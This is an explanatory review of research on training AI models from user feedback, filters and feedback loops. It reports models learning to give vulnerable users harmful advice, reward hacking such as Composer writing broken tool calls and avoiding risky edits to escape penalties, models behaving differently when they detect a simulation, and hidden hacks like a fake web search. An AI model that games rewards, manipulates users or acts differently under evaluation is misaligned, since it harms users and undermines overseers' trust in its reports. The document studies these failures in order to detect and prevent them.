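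A filter can change which kind of harm the model learns. Suppose 100 harmful conversations have high ratings, and the model lies in 90 of them and tries to discourage a booking in the other 10. A filter that catches 98% of the lies and 20% of the attempts to discourage a booking leaves about two lies and eight attempts. This removes 90% of the harmful examples, but the share that discourage a booking rises from 10% to about 80%.

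The filter removed most of the clearly harmful therapy conversations, but the model still learned from the borderline ones to give harmful advice.

Standard tests often failed to detect the problem. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Adding safety data improved some scores but did not fix the behaviour in therapy conversations. The tests probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful advice.

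The model's written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning of harmful advice either. When the researchers asked the therapy-talk model to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it wrote that a restaurant owner recovering from addiction needed methamphetamine to keep his job.

### How realistic the simulation was

No real users took part, and some of the situations were unrealistic, since the booking tool always failed and the risks users took in action advice turned out well. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it does. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. Repeated training on real users would also be expensive and might be unethical. They cite experiments by Wen and colleagues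 as supporting evidence from real people, although later work has cast doubt on the reading half.

This answers the objection that most people wouldn't reward harmful advice, but real feedback is also much rarer than in the simulation, where every conversation received a rating. If one conversation in 300 involves a severely vulnerable user and one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, as at Meta, then about one reply in 300,000 gets a heart from such a user. A million replies would yield about three of these hearts, probably too few to teach a model anything, but a billion would yield more than 3,000. The risk is therefore greatest for very large products and for those that infer satisfaction from every message instead of waiting for a click.

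Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. This fits their argument, but those platforms offer companionship and may attract more vulnerable people.

### Tests on more models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated every setting except booking assistance with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible, so the study didn't retest the 2% result. It used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same request (here, five) and reinforces the better ones. GRPO can reinforce a harmful answer only if it appears among those five, whereas KTO can pick out one unusual harmful answer from 160 conversations.

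For each model, the researchers measured how much more harmfully it treated susceptible users than others. They calculated the correlation between this difference and model size, on a scale from −1 to 1. Larger models targeted susceptible users less in therapy talk (−0.84), but more in action advice (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72).

To find out why, the researchers made action advice more like therapy talk in three steps. They told the model it was a therapist, then explicitly described the user's vulnerability, and finally removed differences in writing style between the two groups. After all three changes, the results were close to those for therapy talk. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit warnings, but they are also better at detecting from a person's writing that they want approval.

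Larger size alone didn't protect users in therapy conversations. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training behaved about as badly as the smallest chat models. Testing models before feedback training wouldn't have been enough to protect users either. In one family, the 4-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter models all started out treating susceptible users and other users equally, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended up targeting susceptible users more than the family's two smallest models did.

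These results show that the effect isn't specific to KTO or to one model. However, all 11 models date from 2023 or 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

### Composer and Tab

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which learns from users' reactions in five-hour cycles, provides a real example of avoidance. In the A/B test that found the 2.28% rise in lasting edits, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Jackson and colleagues give no base rates or margins of error. The new version's response delay was also 10.3% shorter, which may have prevented some complaints.

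Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to avoid negative rewards by writing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

This can happen even though a discarded example teaches the model nothing directly. On a hard task, most valid attempts fail, so training makes them less probable. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so responses that training never penalizes become more probable. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples, but it doesn't explain how the team discovered the broken calls.

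Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns 1 point, a bad edit loses 1, and a question earns 0. An edit that succeeds with probability s earns 2s − 1 on average, so a question earns more whenever s is below 50%, even if the request is clear. Cursor wanted Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but the reward didn't penalise it for asking too many questions. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

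Avoidance can also inflate measures of success. If an agent attempts only easy edits, a larger share of its edits will survive. A rise in that share is therefore good evidence of improvement only if the agent still attempts hard edits.

Holding back is part of the design of Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate this with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

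0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore learns to show a suggestion only when p is above 25%. A programmer who sees no suggestion can keep typing, so a reward of zero for showing nothing is reasonable. But someone who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets an unnecessary question still has the bug.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulations, but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. Jackson and colleagues also argue that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That is true by definition, but reward hacking occurs when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

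The claim is most convincing for hacks that users can see and dislike, though even a conspicuous one can last through several model versions. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that some users and OpenAI noticed a further increase after GPT-5.4, and an investigation then found the first link to the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains that the company removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and mentioned goblins even more often.

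Users won't complain about a visible hack if they like it. For example, Han and colleagues found a chatbot repeating affectionate farewells, and users gave it more hearts than they gave the original.

Live training also avoids hacks that depend on an artificial task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks in which Composer has to rebuild a feature that Cursor has deleted from a program. The model sometimes recovered the missing information from a leftover cache or by decompiling the program (converting it back into readable code). This defeated the purpose of the exercise, but it might help a real user who had lost the code. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, says the model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behaves differently there than in production. Still, Cursor found the deleted-code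 hacks with automated monitoring tools, so developers can detect hacking in a simulation without users.

Users are much less help when a hack is hidden. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a way to catch such behaviour. They took real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, had the new model write the next reply, and used an automated auditor to look for new kinds of misbehaviour. The audit would have found the calculator trick before release. However, the method greatly underestimated how common the trick would be in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. The audit used real conversations as a source of realistic requests and did not depend on users noticing the hack.

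Avoidance can be hard to spot from a single interaction. Composer's users could see its questions, but any one of them might have been sensible. The problem became apparent from the falling number of edits across many users.

Users are least likely to report a model's influence when it succeeds, because they no longer have a reason to complain. For example, if an assistant talks a user out of a trip, the user won't report a failed booking. Random audits can also miss the problem. If a model behaves harmfully in one conversation in 300, an audit of 300 random conversations has a 37% chance of containing no harmful ones. An audit needs about 900 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the auditor still has to recognise it.

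A more direct test is to give the model two copies of the same conversation that differ only in a sign of vulnerability, and compare its replies. Williams and colleagues used pairs of nearly identical conversations to show that their own models targeted vulnerable users. But a developer has to guess which sign to vary, and few would think to test, for example, the user's favourite colour.

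## Feedback loops between a model and its future training data

A model can shape its future training data without manipulating anyone. Suppose an online shop uses a model to tag its products, and the model tags a water-resistant jacket as waterproof. A busy employee accepts the tag without checking the jacket, and the shop stores it as a label approved by a person. The next version of the model then trains on the earlier version's mistake as if someone had independently confirmed it.

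A feedback loop is a cycle in which a deployed model shapes the data on which it or its successor trains. One way to recognise it is to ask whether the data would have been different if nobody had used the model. Over-optimisation is a different problem, because it can happen in a single training run against a reward model that never changes. Forgetting, the loss of old skills during training on new material, can happen even when all of that material comes from people who never saw the model. Training on text written by earlier models can make rare words and ideas disappear, even without any users. These problems can occur together, for example when people publish a chatbot's answers as their own and a developer collects them as training data.

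In the shop, the loop exists because employees defer to the model. A loop can also form when the model controls what users see. If an assistant never recommends a certain jacket, nobody buys or praises it, and the data contain no evidence that it was a good choice. Finally, dissatisfied users may leave, so later versions learn only from those who stay.

Suppose half of a coding assistant's users write in a common programming language and half in a rare one. Each month the assistant satisfies 90% of the first group and 70% of the second, and a fifth of the dissatisfied users leave. After a year with no newcomers, the second group's share has fallen from 50% to 38%. Average satisfaction has risen from 80% to 82%, although the assistant hasn't improved for anyone. The next version will be trained on less data from the rare language, which may drive away more of that language's users.

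### How copied mistakes accumulate

A simple model shows how much harm deference can do. Users copy the model's answer with probability t. Otherwise they answer independently and are wrong at rate h. If the model is currently wrong at rate e, a share te + (1 − t)h of the new labels is wrong. Retraining is imperfect and adds a further error a, so

next error rate = te + (1 − t)h + a.

The error rate stops changing when it reaches

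h + a/(1 − t).

The last term is large when t is high because users pass on a share t of newly added errors to the next version, t² to the one after that, and so on. The table uses h = 0.05 and a = 0.01. It also shows the error rate a developer would measure by comparing the model's answers with users' labels, assuming each question has two possible answers and users and the model make mistakes independently.

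| Share of answers copied (t) | True error rate, once settled | Error rate measured against users' labels | Retraining rounds to get halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 10.4% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 5.7% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 15% | 1.9% | 7 |
| 0.95 | 25% | 1.4% | 14 |

The more users copy a model's output, the worse the model gets, even though it appears to improve. A product that updates every five hours goes through seven rounds of updates in about a day and a half.

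Nobody knows t for most products, but it is probably high for mistakes that are hard to see, such as the silent defects that programmers usually missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

This calculation simplifies by using the same value of t for right and wrong answers, and for easy and hard questions. It also assumes that the new model reproduces every wrong label, but scattered mistakes tend to average out when similar cases have correct labels. Data from before the model's release would also dilute the copied mistakes. On the other hand, the calculation ignores cases in which the model's answer changes the true outcome.

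### Hospital models that change their own records

Medical predictions can change outcomes in this way. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If it wrongly predicts a death, doctors may stop trying to cure the patient and only relieve symptoms. The patient may then die, and the hospital's records will show that the prediction was correct.

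The researchers simulated this with records of 31,269 hospital stays, about 10% of which ended in death. They trained models on the records from 1996 and 1997, the earliest available, and updated the models every year until 2019. Whenever a model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor trusted it, the researchers changed the survivor's label to a death. At the start, the models wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors. If the doctor always trusted the model, the labels for 100 new patients would therefore include about 10 real deaths and 18 false ones.

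The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. A model updated on correct labels did best, followed by one they never updated, and then by one updated on the altered labels. A hospital that can't break the feedback loop may therefore do better by not retraining its model.

The damage also doesn't always show up in AUC. In another test, AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while false alarms kept rising, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order but put more and more survivors above the cut-off for predicting death.

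False alarms rose more slowly when doctors trusted the model only some of the time. The researchers also tried having doctors trust the model less when it raised more false alarms on its original training data. This helped one type of model but not another. The second type's cut-off rose with each update, which reduced its false alarms on the old data, so doctors trusted it more.

Adam and colleagues then tried removing suspect records before each update. Removing every patient the model had predicted would die worked best, and came close to removing exactly the records with false labels. Removing recorded deaths at random until the death rate returned to normal worked nearly as well. Removing the model's least confident predictions did worse than random removal, although it sounds more sensible. However, the best method prevents the model from learning from new deaths that it predicted correctly.

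A possible warning sign is a sudden rise in the share of recorded deaths that the model had predicted. For models trained on 100 patients, a statistical test detected this rise after 40 new patients, but by then the false-alarm rate had increased from 10% to 26.5%. For models trained on 1,000 patients, the test detected it after 60 new patients, when the false-alarm rate was still 10%.

A follow-up by Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, added data on incomes and credit risk, and mostly assumed that every false alarm becomes a label. Several ordinary design choices turned out to matter:

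- **The cut-off:** Choosing the cut-off with the best initial balance between missed deaths and false alarms gave a false-alarm rate of 19% on the hospital data. A stricter cut-off, with a rate of 9%, gave better results in the long run.
- **The size of the model:** Without a loop, a network with four hidden layers eventually outperformed the simplest model. With a loop and a false-alarm rate of 20%, it deteriorated much faster, because it could fit the false labels more closely. Standard techniques for preventing overfitting reduced the damage substantially.
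- **Old data:** Frequent updates did no more harm than rare ones if the researchers kept all the old data. If they kept only recent data, frequent updates did more harm.

The false labels were hard to find, and none of three detection methods did better than chance on the credit data. Loops produce systematic errors, and a false label agrees with the model's existing predictions for similar cases.

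Correct predictions can corrupt the records too. CHARTwatch, a system at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto, warns staff that a patient may soon deteriorate. If staff act and the patient stays well, the warning looks like a false alarm, and a retrained model may learn to stop flagging similar patients. *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (Colacci, Adam and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and used the results to simulate retraining. Each round lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses accumulated over repeated rounds.

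Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, so they were far from the full trust assumed in the worst-case simulations. Removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate from the training data seemed to help, but it also removes real false alarms, which are needed to improve the system.

### Why a stable model need not be a good one

Repeated retraining doesn't always produce a stable model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when it does. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, and a model stable if retraining it on the data that result from its own use would leave it unchanged.

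Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting at a low interest rate and a 30% chance at a high one. A bank that predicts 30% charges the high rate, sees 30% of such borrowers default, and has no reason to change its model. If it had predicted 10% and charged the low rate, 10% would have defaulted, and it would have had no reason to change that model either. The bank can't learn from its data that the second model would also have been accurate, or that it would have been better for borrowers.

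Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from an optimal one, which has the lowest prediction error after accounting for its influence on outcomes. In the example, predicting 10% is optimal because defaults are then rarer and easier to predict. But even an optimal model can be bad for people, since a prediction of 100% would be perfectly accurate if the interest rate were so high that every borrower defaulted.

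For models that meet certain mathematical conditions, retraining converges to a single stable model if

sensitivity × smoothness / curvature < 1.

Sensitivity is how far the data move when the model's parameters change by one unit. Smoothness is a limit on how fast the slope of the training loss can change, and curvature is how sharply the loss rises around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most sensitivity times smoothness, divided by curvature. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to less than a thousandth of its starting value. In this setting, the stable and optimal models are close together if the data aren't very sensitive to the model.

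When people react strongly to a model's predictions, repeated retraining may never settle on a stable model. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers may fill it. The retrained app predicts a jam, drivers stay away, and the next version predicts a clear road again. The loss functions of large neural networks don't have the curvature the theorem requires, so it doesn't guarantee that retraining a chat assistant will settle.

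Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic about models with a strong influence. In Hardt's main example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video, then displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Watch time therefore depends partly on the video's quality and partly on the prediction:

next prediction = (α × quality + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ).

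Here α and β are the strengths of the two influences, and δ is a penalty that pulls predictions towards zero. The error calculation above has the same form, with users' independent judgements in place of quality and t in place of β. If β is 1.5 and there is no penalty, predictions grow without limit. A penalty of δ = 1 makes them settle at a level proportional to quality. These predictions are the wrong size but still rank the videos correctly, even if α is small.

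The ranking can go wrong when the platform's influence varies between videos. For example, quality might add 1.0 to the prediction for one video and 0.8 for another, while only the second benefits from promotion, with a β of 0.5. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 1.0 and 1.6, so the worse video ranks first. A signal that doesn't depend on the model can also be misleading. If users consistently reward flattery, retraining can settle on it.

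### When the model decides what users see

Recommender systems, which choose the videos, songs or products that people see, retrain often and learn from clicks on their own suggestions. Mansoury and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Adam and colleagues, found that this feedback loop makes popular items still more popular, reduces the variety of recommendations, and makes different users' experiences more alike. The study shows how choices can narrow, but because it simulated users' responses, it does not measure how much they narrow on a real platform.

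Findings from real platforms are mixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) cites randomised trials in which recommendations entrenched people's views and other studies that found no such effect. It also notes that systematic reviews haven't reached a definite conclusion.

The same narrowing can happen to a model that writes text. Suppose a writing assistant produces formal and breezy drafts in equal numbers. It shows each user two random drafts and trains on the one they pick. If users choose the breezy draft 55% of the time when the styles differ, its share p grows each round by

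0.1 × p(1 − p).

After 22 rounds, 90% of drafts are breezy, even though 45% of choices between the two styles still favour the formal one.

Users' tastes may also change with exposure. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers users whose preferences drift towards whatever the model produces. It proves that when the model trains only on its own selected outputs, an option with a large enough head start in both the model's output and users' tastes takes over completely. With enough outside data, the process instead leads to the same mix of options from any starting point. In the example above, where tastes are fixed, the breezy share would stay at about 60% if 20% of the training data were an even mix from outside. The paper's general proof uses a conservative bound that would require far more outside data.

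A feedback loop may also become stronger when people let AI agents choose for them. *LLM Biases* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that the long-run variety of recommendations depends on the share of choices users still make themselves.

### Beliefs that return to their source

Qiu and colleagues argue that language models could also lock users into false beliefs. In their mathematical model, each user makes noisy observations of some quantity, tells the AI what they believe, and receives its summary of everyone's beliefs. Users treat the summary as independent evidence, although it includes their own opinion. They therefore count the same observations repeatedly and become more confident than the evidence justifies.

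Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's belief and λ₂ the weight users give the AI's. The group is certain to miss the truth if

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1.

Without lock-in, the group finds the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. This threshold assumes the AI adds up users' beliefs without reducing each person's weight as the group grows. If it gave each of the 100 users a weight of 1/100, users would have to trust the AI more than themselves for lock-in to occur. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust tends to fall as groups get larger.

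They also ran simulations in which a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both 100 people and an authority that summarised their views. On all four topics tested, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group ended up near one extreme. No new evidence entered the discussion. The same model played every part, so its own leanings may explain some of the convergence.

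The real-world evidence comes from about 838,000 WildChat conversations. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at each of three switches to a new model version. When the researchers tracked individual heavy users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

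These results are consistent with a feedback loop but don't establish one, because a new version could change what people ask for even if its developer never trained it on users' messages. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments.

Evidence that models influence users is stronger than evidence that this influence returns to models through training. For example, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a study in which writers who received ideas from a language model produced stories that were individually more creative but more similar to one another. Training a model on those stories would complete the feedback loop.

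### Ways to break the loop and what they cost

A developer can learn about options that a model never shows by showing them to some users at random. Suppose a product with 10,000 requests a day uses an alternative answer for 2% of them, and the alternative succeeds 60% of the time, compared with 70% for the usual answer. Overall success falls by only 0.2 percentage points. Detecting the difference would take about 360 such requests, or two days' worth, by the rule used earlier for hearts. Testing 50 alternatives one after another would take three months.

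Randomising what users see is harder to justify in a hospital, where Adam and colleagues expect that clinicians would lose trust in a model that gave inconsistent predictions for similar patients. It also doesn't stop users from deferring to the model, because they can copy a randomly chosen answer as easily as any other.

Hiding the model's answer does address deference. If a share u of labels comes from people who haven't seen the answer, t in the error calculation becomes t(1 − u). With t at 0.9, hiding the answer in a tenth of cases lowers the settled error rate from 15% to 10.3%, and hiding it in half of them lowers it to 6.8%. Training only on the labels from people who didn't see the answer would remove the loop, but if those are just a tenth of all labels, each round of training might add more error.

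Users lose the model's help in those cases. Adam and colleagues suggest that hospitals record the clinician's opinion before and after the prediction appears, for a random fraction of patients. The clinician still gets the model's help, and the hospital can see how much the prediction changed their mind. But these opinions can be wrong, and the hospital can't learn from them what would have happened under a different treatment.

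A fixed test set with verified answers can reveal damage that users' labels hide, though it doesn't stop a loop. By the same rule, detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% takes about 2,300 verified cases. The answers have to come from before the model's release or from people who haven't seen its output, because a deployed model can also bias the data used to monitor it, as Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) point out. The developer also has to keep paying for new cases, because when products, patients or medical practice change, a model that has correctly adapted may score worse on old ones.

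## Choosing which reactions to learn from over many updates

When a developer retrains a model on its own work, a filter selects which attempts the next version will learn to copy. If the filter accepts a failed attempt, the next version learns to repeat the failure, and the version after that may copy those repeated failures.

### Why a filter that suits a strong model can mislead a weak one

A filter's precision is the share of accepted attempts that truly succeeded. Suppose a model succeeds at a share p of its tasks, and the filter accepts a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures. Then

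precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Let s be 0.6 and f be 0.1. If the model succeeds 80% of the time, 96% of its lessons are correct. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the same filter gives it lessons that are only 60% correct, because it produces 16 times as many failures for each success. In terms of odds,

odds that an accepted attempt succeeded = odds that any attempt succeeded × s/f.

This filter multiplies the odds that a lesson is correct by 6. For 96% of the weak model's lessons to be correct, a filter would have to multiply those odds by 96. If it still accepted 60% of successes, it could accept only one in 160 failures.

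The values of s and f can also change as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic checkers that supply rewards for training. One checker rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Suppose the checker accepted 90% of correct answers from both models, and the weak model was right 20% of the time and the stronger one 80%. Then 41% of the weak model's accepted answers would be correct, compared with 81% of the stronger model's. For the stronger model, filtering would barely help, since 80% of its answers were correct to begin with.

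### How early gains can turn into a decline

If each new version reproduced the mix of attempts that passed the filter above, the success rate would rise from 20% to 60% after one update, 90% after two, and 98% after three. Real filters don't work this well because they let through some kinds of failure much more often than others.

Suppose 20% of attempts succeed, 75% fail obviously, and 5% fail in a way the filter usually misses. The filter accepts 60% of the successes, 5% of the obvious failures and 90% of the hidden ones. Overall it still accepts about 10% of failures, but the result is very different.

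| Rounds of training | Attempts that succeed | Attempts that the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 59% | 56% |
| 2 | 63% | 70% |
| 3 | 54% | 74% |
| 4 | 44% | 77% |
| 5 | 35% | 80% |

Training first removes the obvious failures, so the success rate rises. Hidden failures then replace successes, because hidden failures pass the filter more often. A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would think the model was steadily improving.

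Making the filter stricter by the same proportion for every kind of attempt wouldn't help. If it accepted half as many of each kind, the success rates in the table would stay the same. Similarly, *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that repeated retraining moves a model towards whatever the filter treats as correct, and that the filter's selectivity affects only how fast the model moves.

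Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, although it also uses rejected attempts. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when all failures are alike, a model learns if s is greater than f, drifts if they are equal, and gets worse if s is smaller. In the example, s exceeds f by about 0.5 on average, but the filter accepts hidden failures more often than successes, so training would still favour those failures. Gupta and Joshi found this pattern across the studies they reviewed, where random mistakes mostly slowed learning, but wrongly accepted answers that the model could learn to produce sometimes caused a collapse. In one arithmetic experiment, a model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" ended with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker.

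### Nightly training for up to a year

Kongsilp compared filters over 127 simulated runs lasting between 14 days and a year. Most runs used the simulated shop and a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Tests on 50 shopping tasks not used in training scored each purchase from 0 to 100 on how well it matched the request.

The true-outcome filter accepted any purchase that earned at least half marks. The stated-verdict filter was a fixed rule whose input was the type of reaction the simulated shopper had chosen to give, so it could never misclassify a reaction. In self-judgment, the model reviewed its own attempt, with or without the shopper's comments. Finally, a separate model, the reader, judged from the request and the shopper's reaction, without seeing the purchase. Its weights stayed frozen, so nightly training couldn't change how it judged.

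| Filter | Simulated shopper | Average score on day 14 | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | 0.2 |
| Stated verdict | Plain | 41.6 | 23.1 |
| Self-judgment | Plain | 27.0 | 11.9 |
| Self-judgment with comments | Plain | 23.1 | 17.0 |
| No training | Plain | 14.2 | 2.2 |
| Reader, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 | 21.3 |
| Reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 | 30.8 |
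| Reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 | 25.3 |

Each average covers five runs, except that one of the self-judgment runs crashed. The plain shopper used a fixed sentence for each outcome or stayed silent, while the realistic one could also be vague, polite or lukewarm. The true-outcome filter scored 62 or 63 with both shoppers. It isn't perfectly comparable with the other filters, because under those the model got one retry after a rejected attempt, and successful retries became extra training examples.

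Self-judgment worked well at first. By day 7, the runs without comments averaged 55 and those with comments 45. By day 14, all nine runs had fallen below their own day-7 scores. Kongsilp then ran self-judgment with comments five times for a year each. These runs peaked at an average of 52 around day 6, but were back to their starting average of 15 by day 14 and averaged 5 after a year. A single run trained on true outcomes scored 61 on the last day.

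Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, two of which froze older adapters to protect what they contained. Scores still fell for all four, from 46–53 on day 7 to 26–38 on day 14, so overwritten adapter weights probably don't explain the decline. Hidden failures are a plausible cause, since 17% to 47% of the lessons in self-judging runs were failed attempts. But among those runs, the share of failures only weakly distinguished good results from bad ones.

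Mistaken approval can also accumulate without any retraining. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models answered questions about medical images and checked their answers over five turns, with each verdict feeding into the next attempt. By the fifth turn, 76% to 98.5% of the cases that started with a wrong answer had received at least one false approval. Five of the six models were less accurate at the end than at the start.

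### Polite thanks for failed attempts

Version 1 of the reader learned from satisfaction labels in chat logs. With the plain shopper, it accepted at most seven attempts per run in two weeks, but four of the five runs ended between 34 and 59.

Kongsilp built version 2 with labels from a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it with the realistic shopper. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. That night, each of those three had learned from one, two or three polite messages written by shoppers who were giving up. In one case, the model bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers, and the shopper left after writing, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The reader gave this message its top score with 92% confidence.

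Version 3 first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. If it isn't, the reader abstains and the attempt goes unused. On the same recorded reactions, version 3 mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for version 2. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. The test favours version 3, since Kongsilp designed that version after seeing these failures and included a nearly identical message in its labelling guide.

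Four of the five runs with version 3 scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. The fifth fell to 0 after learning from one give-up on the first night. If 24 of the day's 30 attempts fail, even a filter that accepts only 1% of failures has a 21% chance of accepting at least one. Runs with a reader had at most six lessons on the first night, so a single failure could be a large part of that night's training.

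### Clean lessons that were too few

The four successful runs with version 3 later declined despite high precision. Their scores fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, when runs trained on true outcomes still averaged 62. Only 2% to 10% of their lessons were failures. But they learned from only about two attempts a day, compared with 20 or 21 for the true-outcome filter, because the reader accepted just 10% to 13% of their good attempts.

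Kongsilp leaves the cause open, but one possibility is too much repetition. Each night's training replayed old examples from a store that held the equivalent of about 40 to 50 lessons. At 20 lessons a day, each lesson leaves the store after two or three days, but at two a day it stays for more than three weeks and the model keeps training on it. Earlier runs with even fewer lessons hadn't faded by day 14, but they may have been too short to show the problem.

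Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* that repeating training examples made a 14-billion-parameter model worse at writing complete video games. When they added exact copies of 67 verified examples to the training data, the share of new games that started without errors fell from 8.8% to 5.6%.

Kongsilp suggests testing the effect of scarcity by limiting the true-outcome filter to two lessons a day. Additional runs that wait for enough new lessons before training would show whether the harm comes from having few lessons or from repeating them.

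### Customer service and unbalanced lessons

Kongsilp also tested version 3 in simulated customer service, where customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their request. The model practised airline and retail tasks for 30 days. The tests also included telecom tasks, which it never practised. The table shows the share of test tasks completed before and after this practice, averaged over three runs.

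| Model and filter | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% | 23% → 13% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, reader | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% | 23% → 4% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32% → 32% | 5% → 5% | 32% → 12% | 21% → 13% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, reader | 35% → 35% | 5% → 5% | 31% → 17% | 21% → 15% |

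For both sizes of model, 80% of the attempts the reader accepted were failures, which its verdicts on conversations with untrained models help explain. In retail it accepted 50% of successes and 6% of failures, but in airline it accepted 6% of successes and 30% of failures. By the precision formula, if a model completes 25% of airline tasks, only 6% of the attempts it learns from would be successes. Some airline requests break the company's rules, so the agent succeeds by refusing them, and customers are less likely to thank it for a refusal.

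Kongsilp thinks the smaller model avoided collapse because it learned from so few conversations. But it accepted 2.4 conversations a day, almost as many as the larger model's 2.6, so the difference in collapse remains unexplained. With three runs per condition, that difference could be due to chance.

Even training on true outcomes lowered the overall scores. All those lessons were correct, but about three quarters came from airline tasks, although the training set had more than twice as many retail tasks. A filter that accepts only successes gives a model more practice at what it already does well. If the larger model had succeeded as often in practice as it did on the tests, with two retail tasks for every airline task, 56% of its lessons would have come from airline tasks at the start and 74% by the end. The drop in retail scores was small enough to be noise, but telecom scores fell in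 all six runs trained on true outcomes. Kongsilp ran no untrained model alongside them, so these drops are relative to each run's own first day.

### Testing the role of precision

Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This is only partly evidence that precision decides the result, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures, so any further lessons must be failures too. Leaving out the runs trained on true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61.

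The first night gives better evidence because every run starts at about the same level. Of the 20 runs with a reader, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those collapsed, ending between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, one never accepted a lesson and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or higher. This still isn't a controlled experiment, since five of the six collapsed runs used version 2, which would also have accepted give-ups on later nights. A fairer test would add one failed attempt to the first night of randomly chosen runs.

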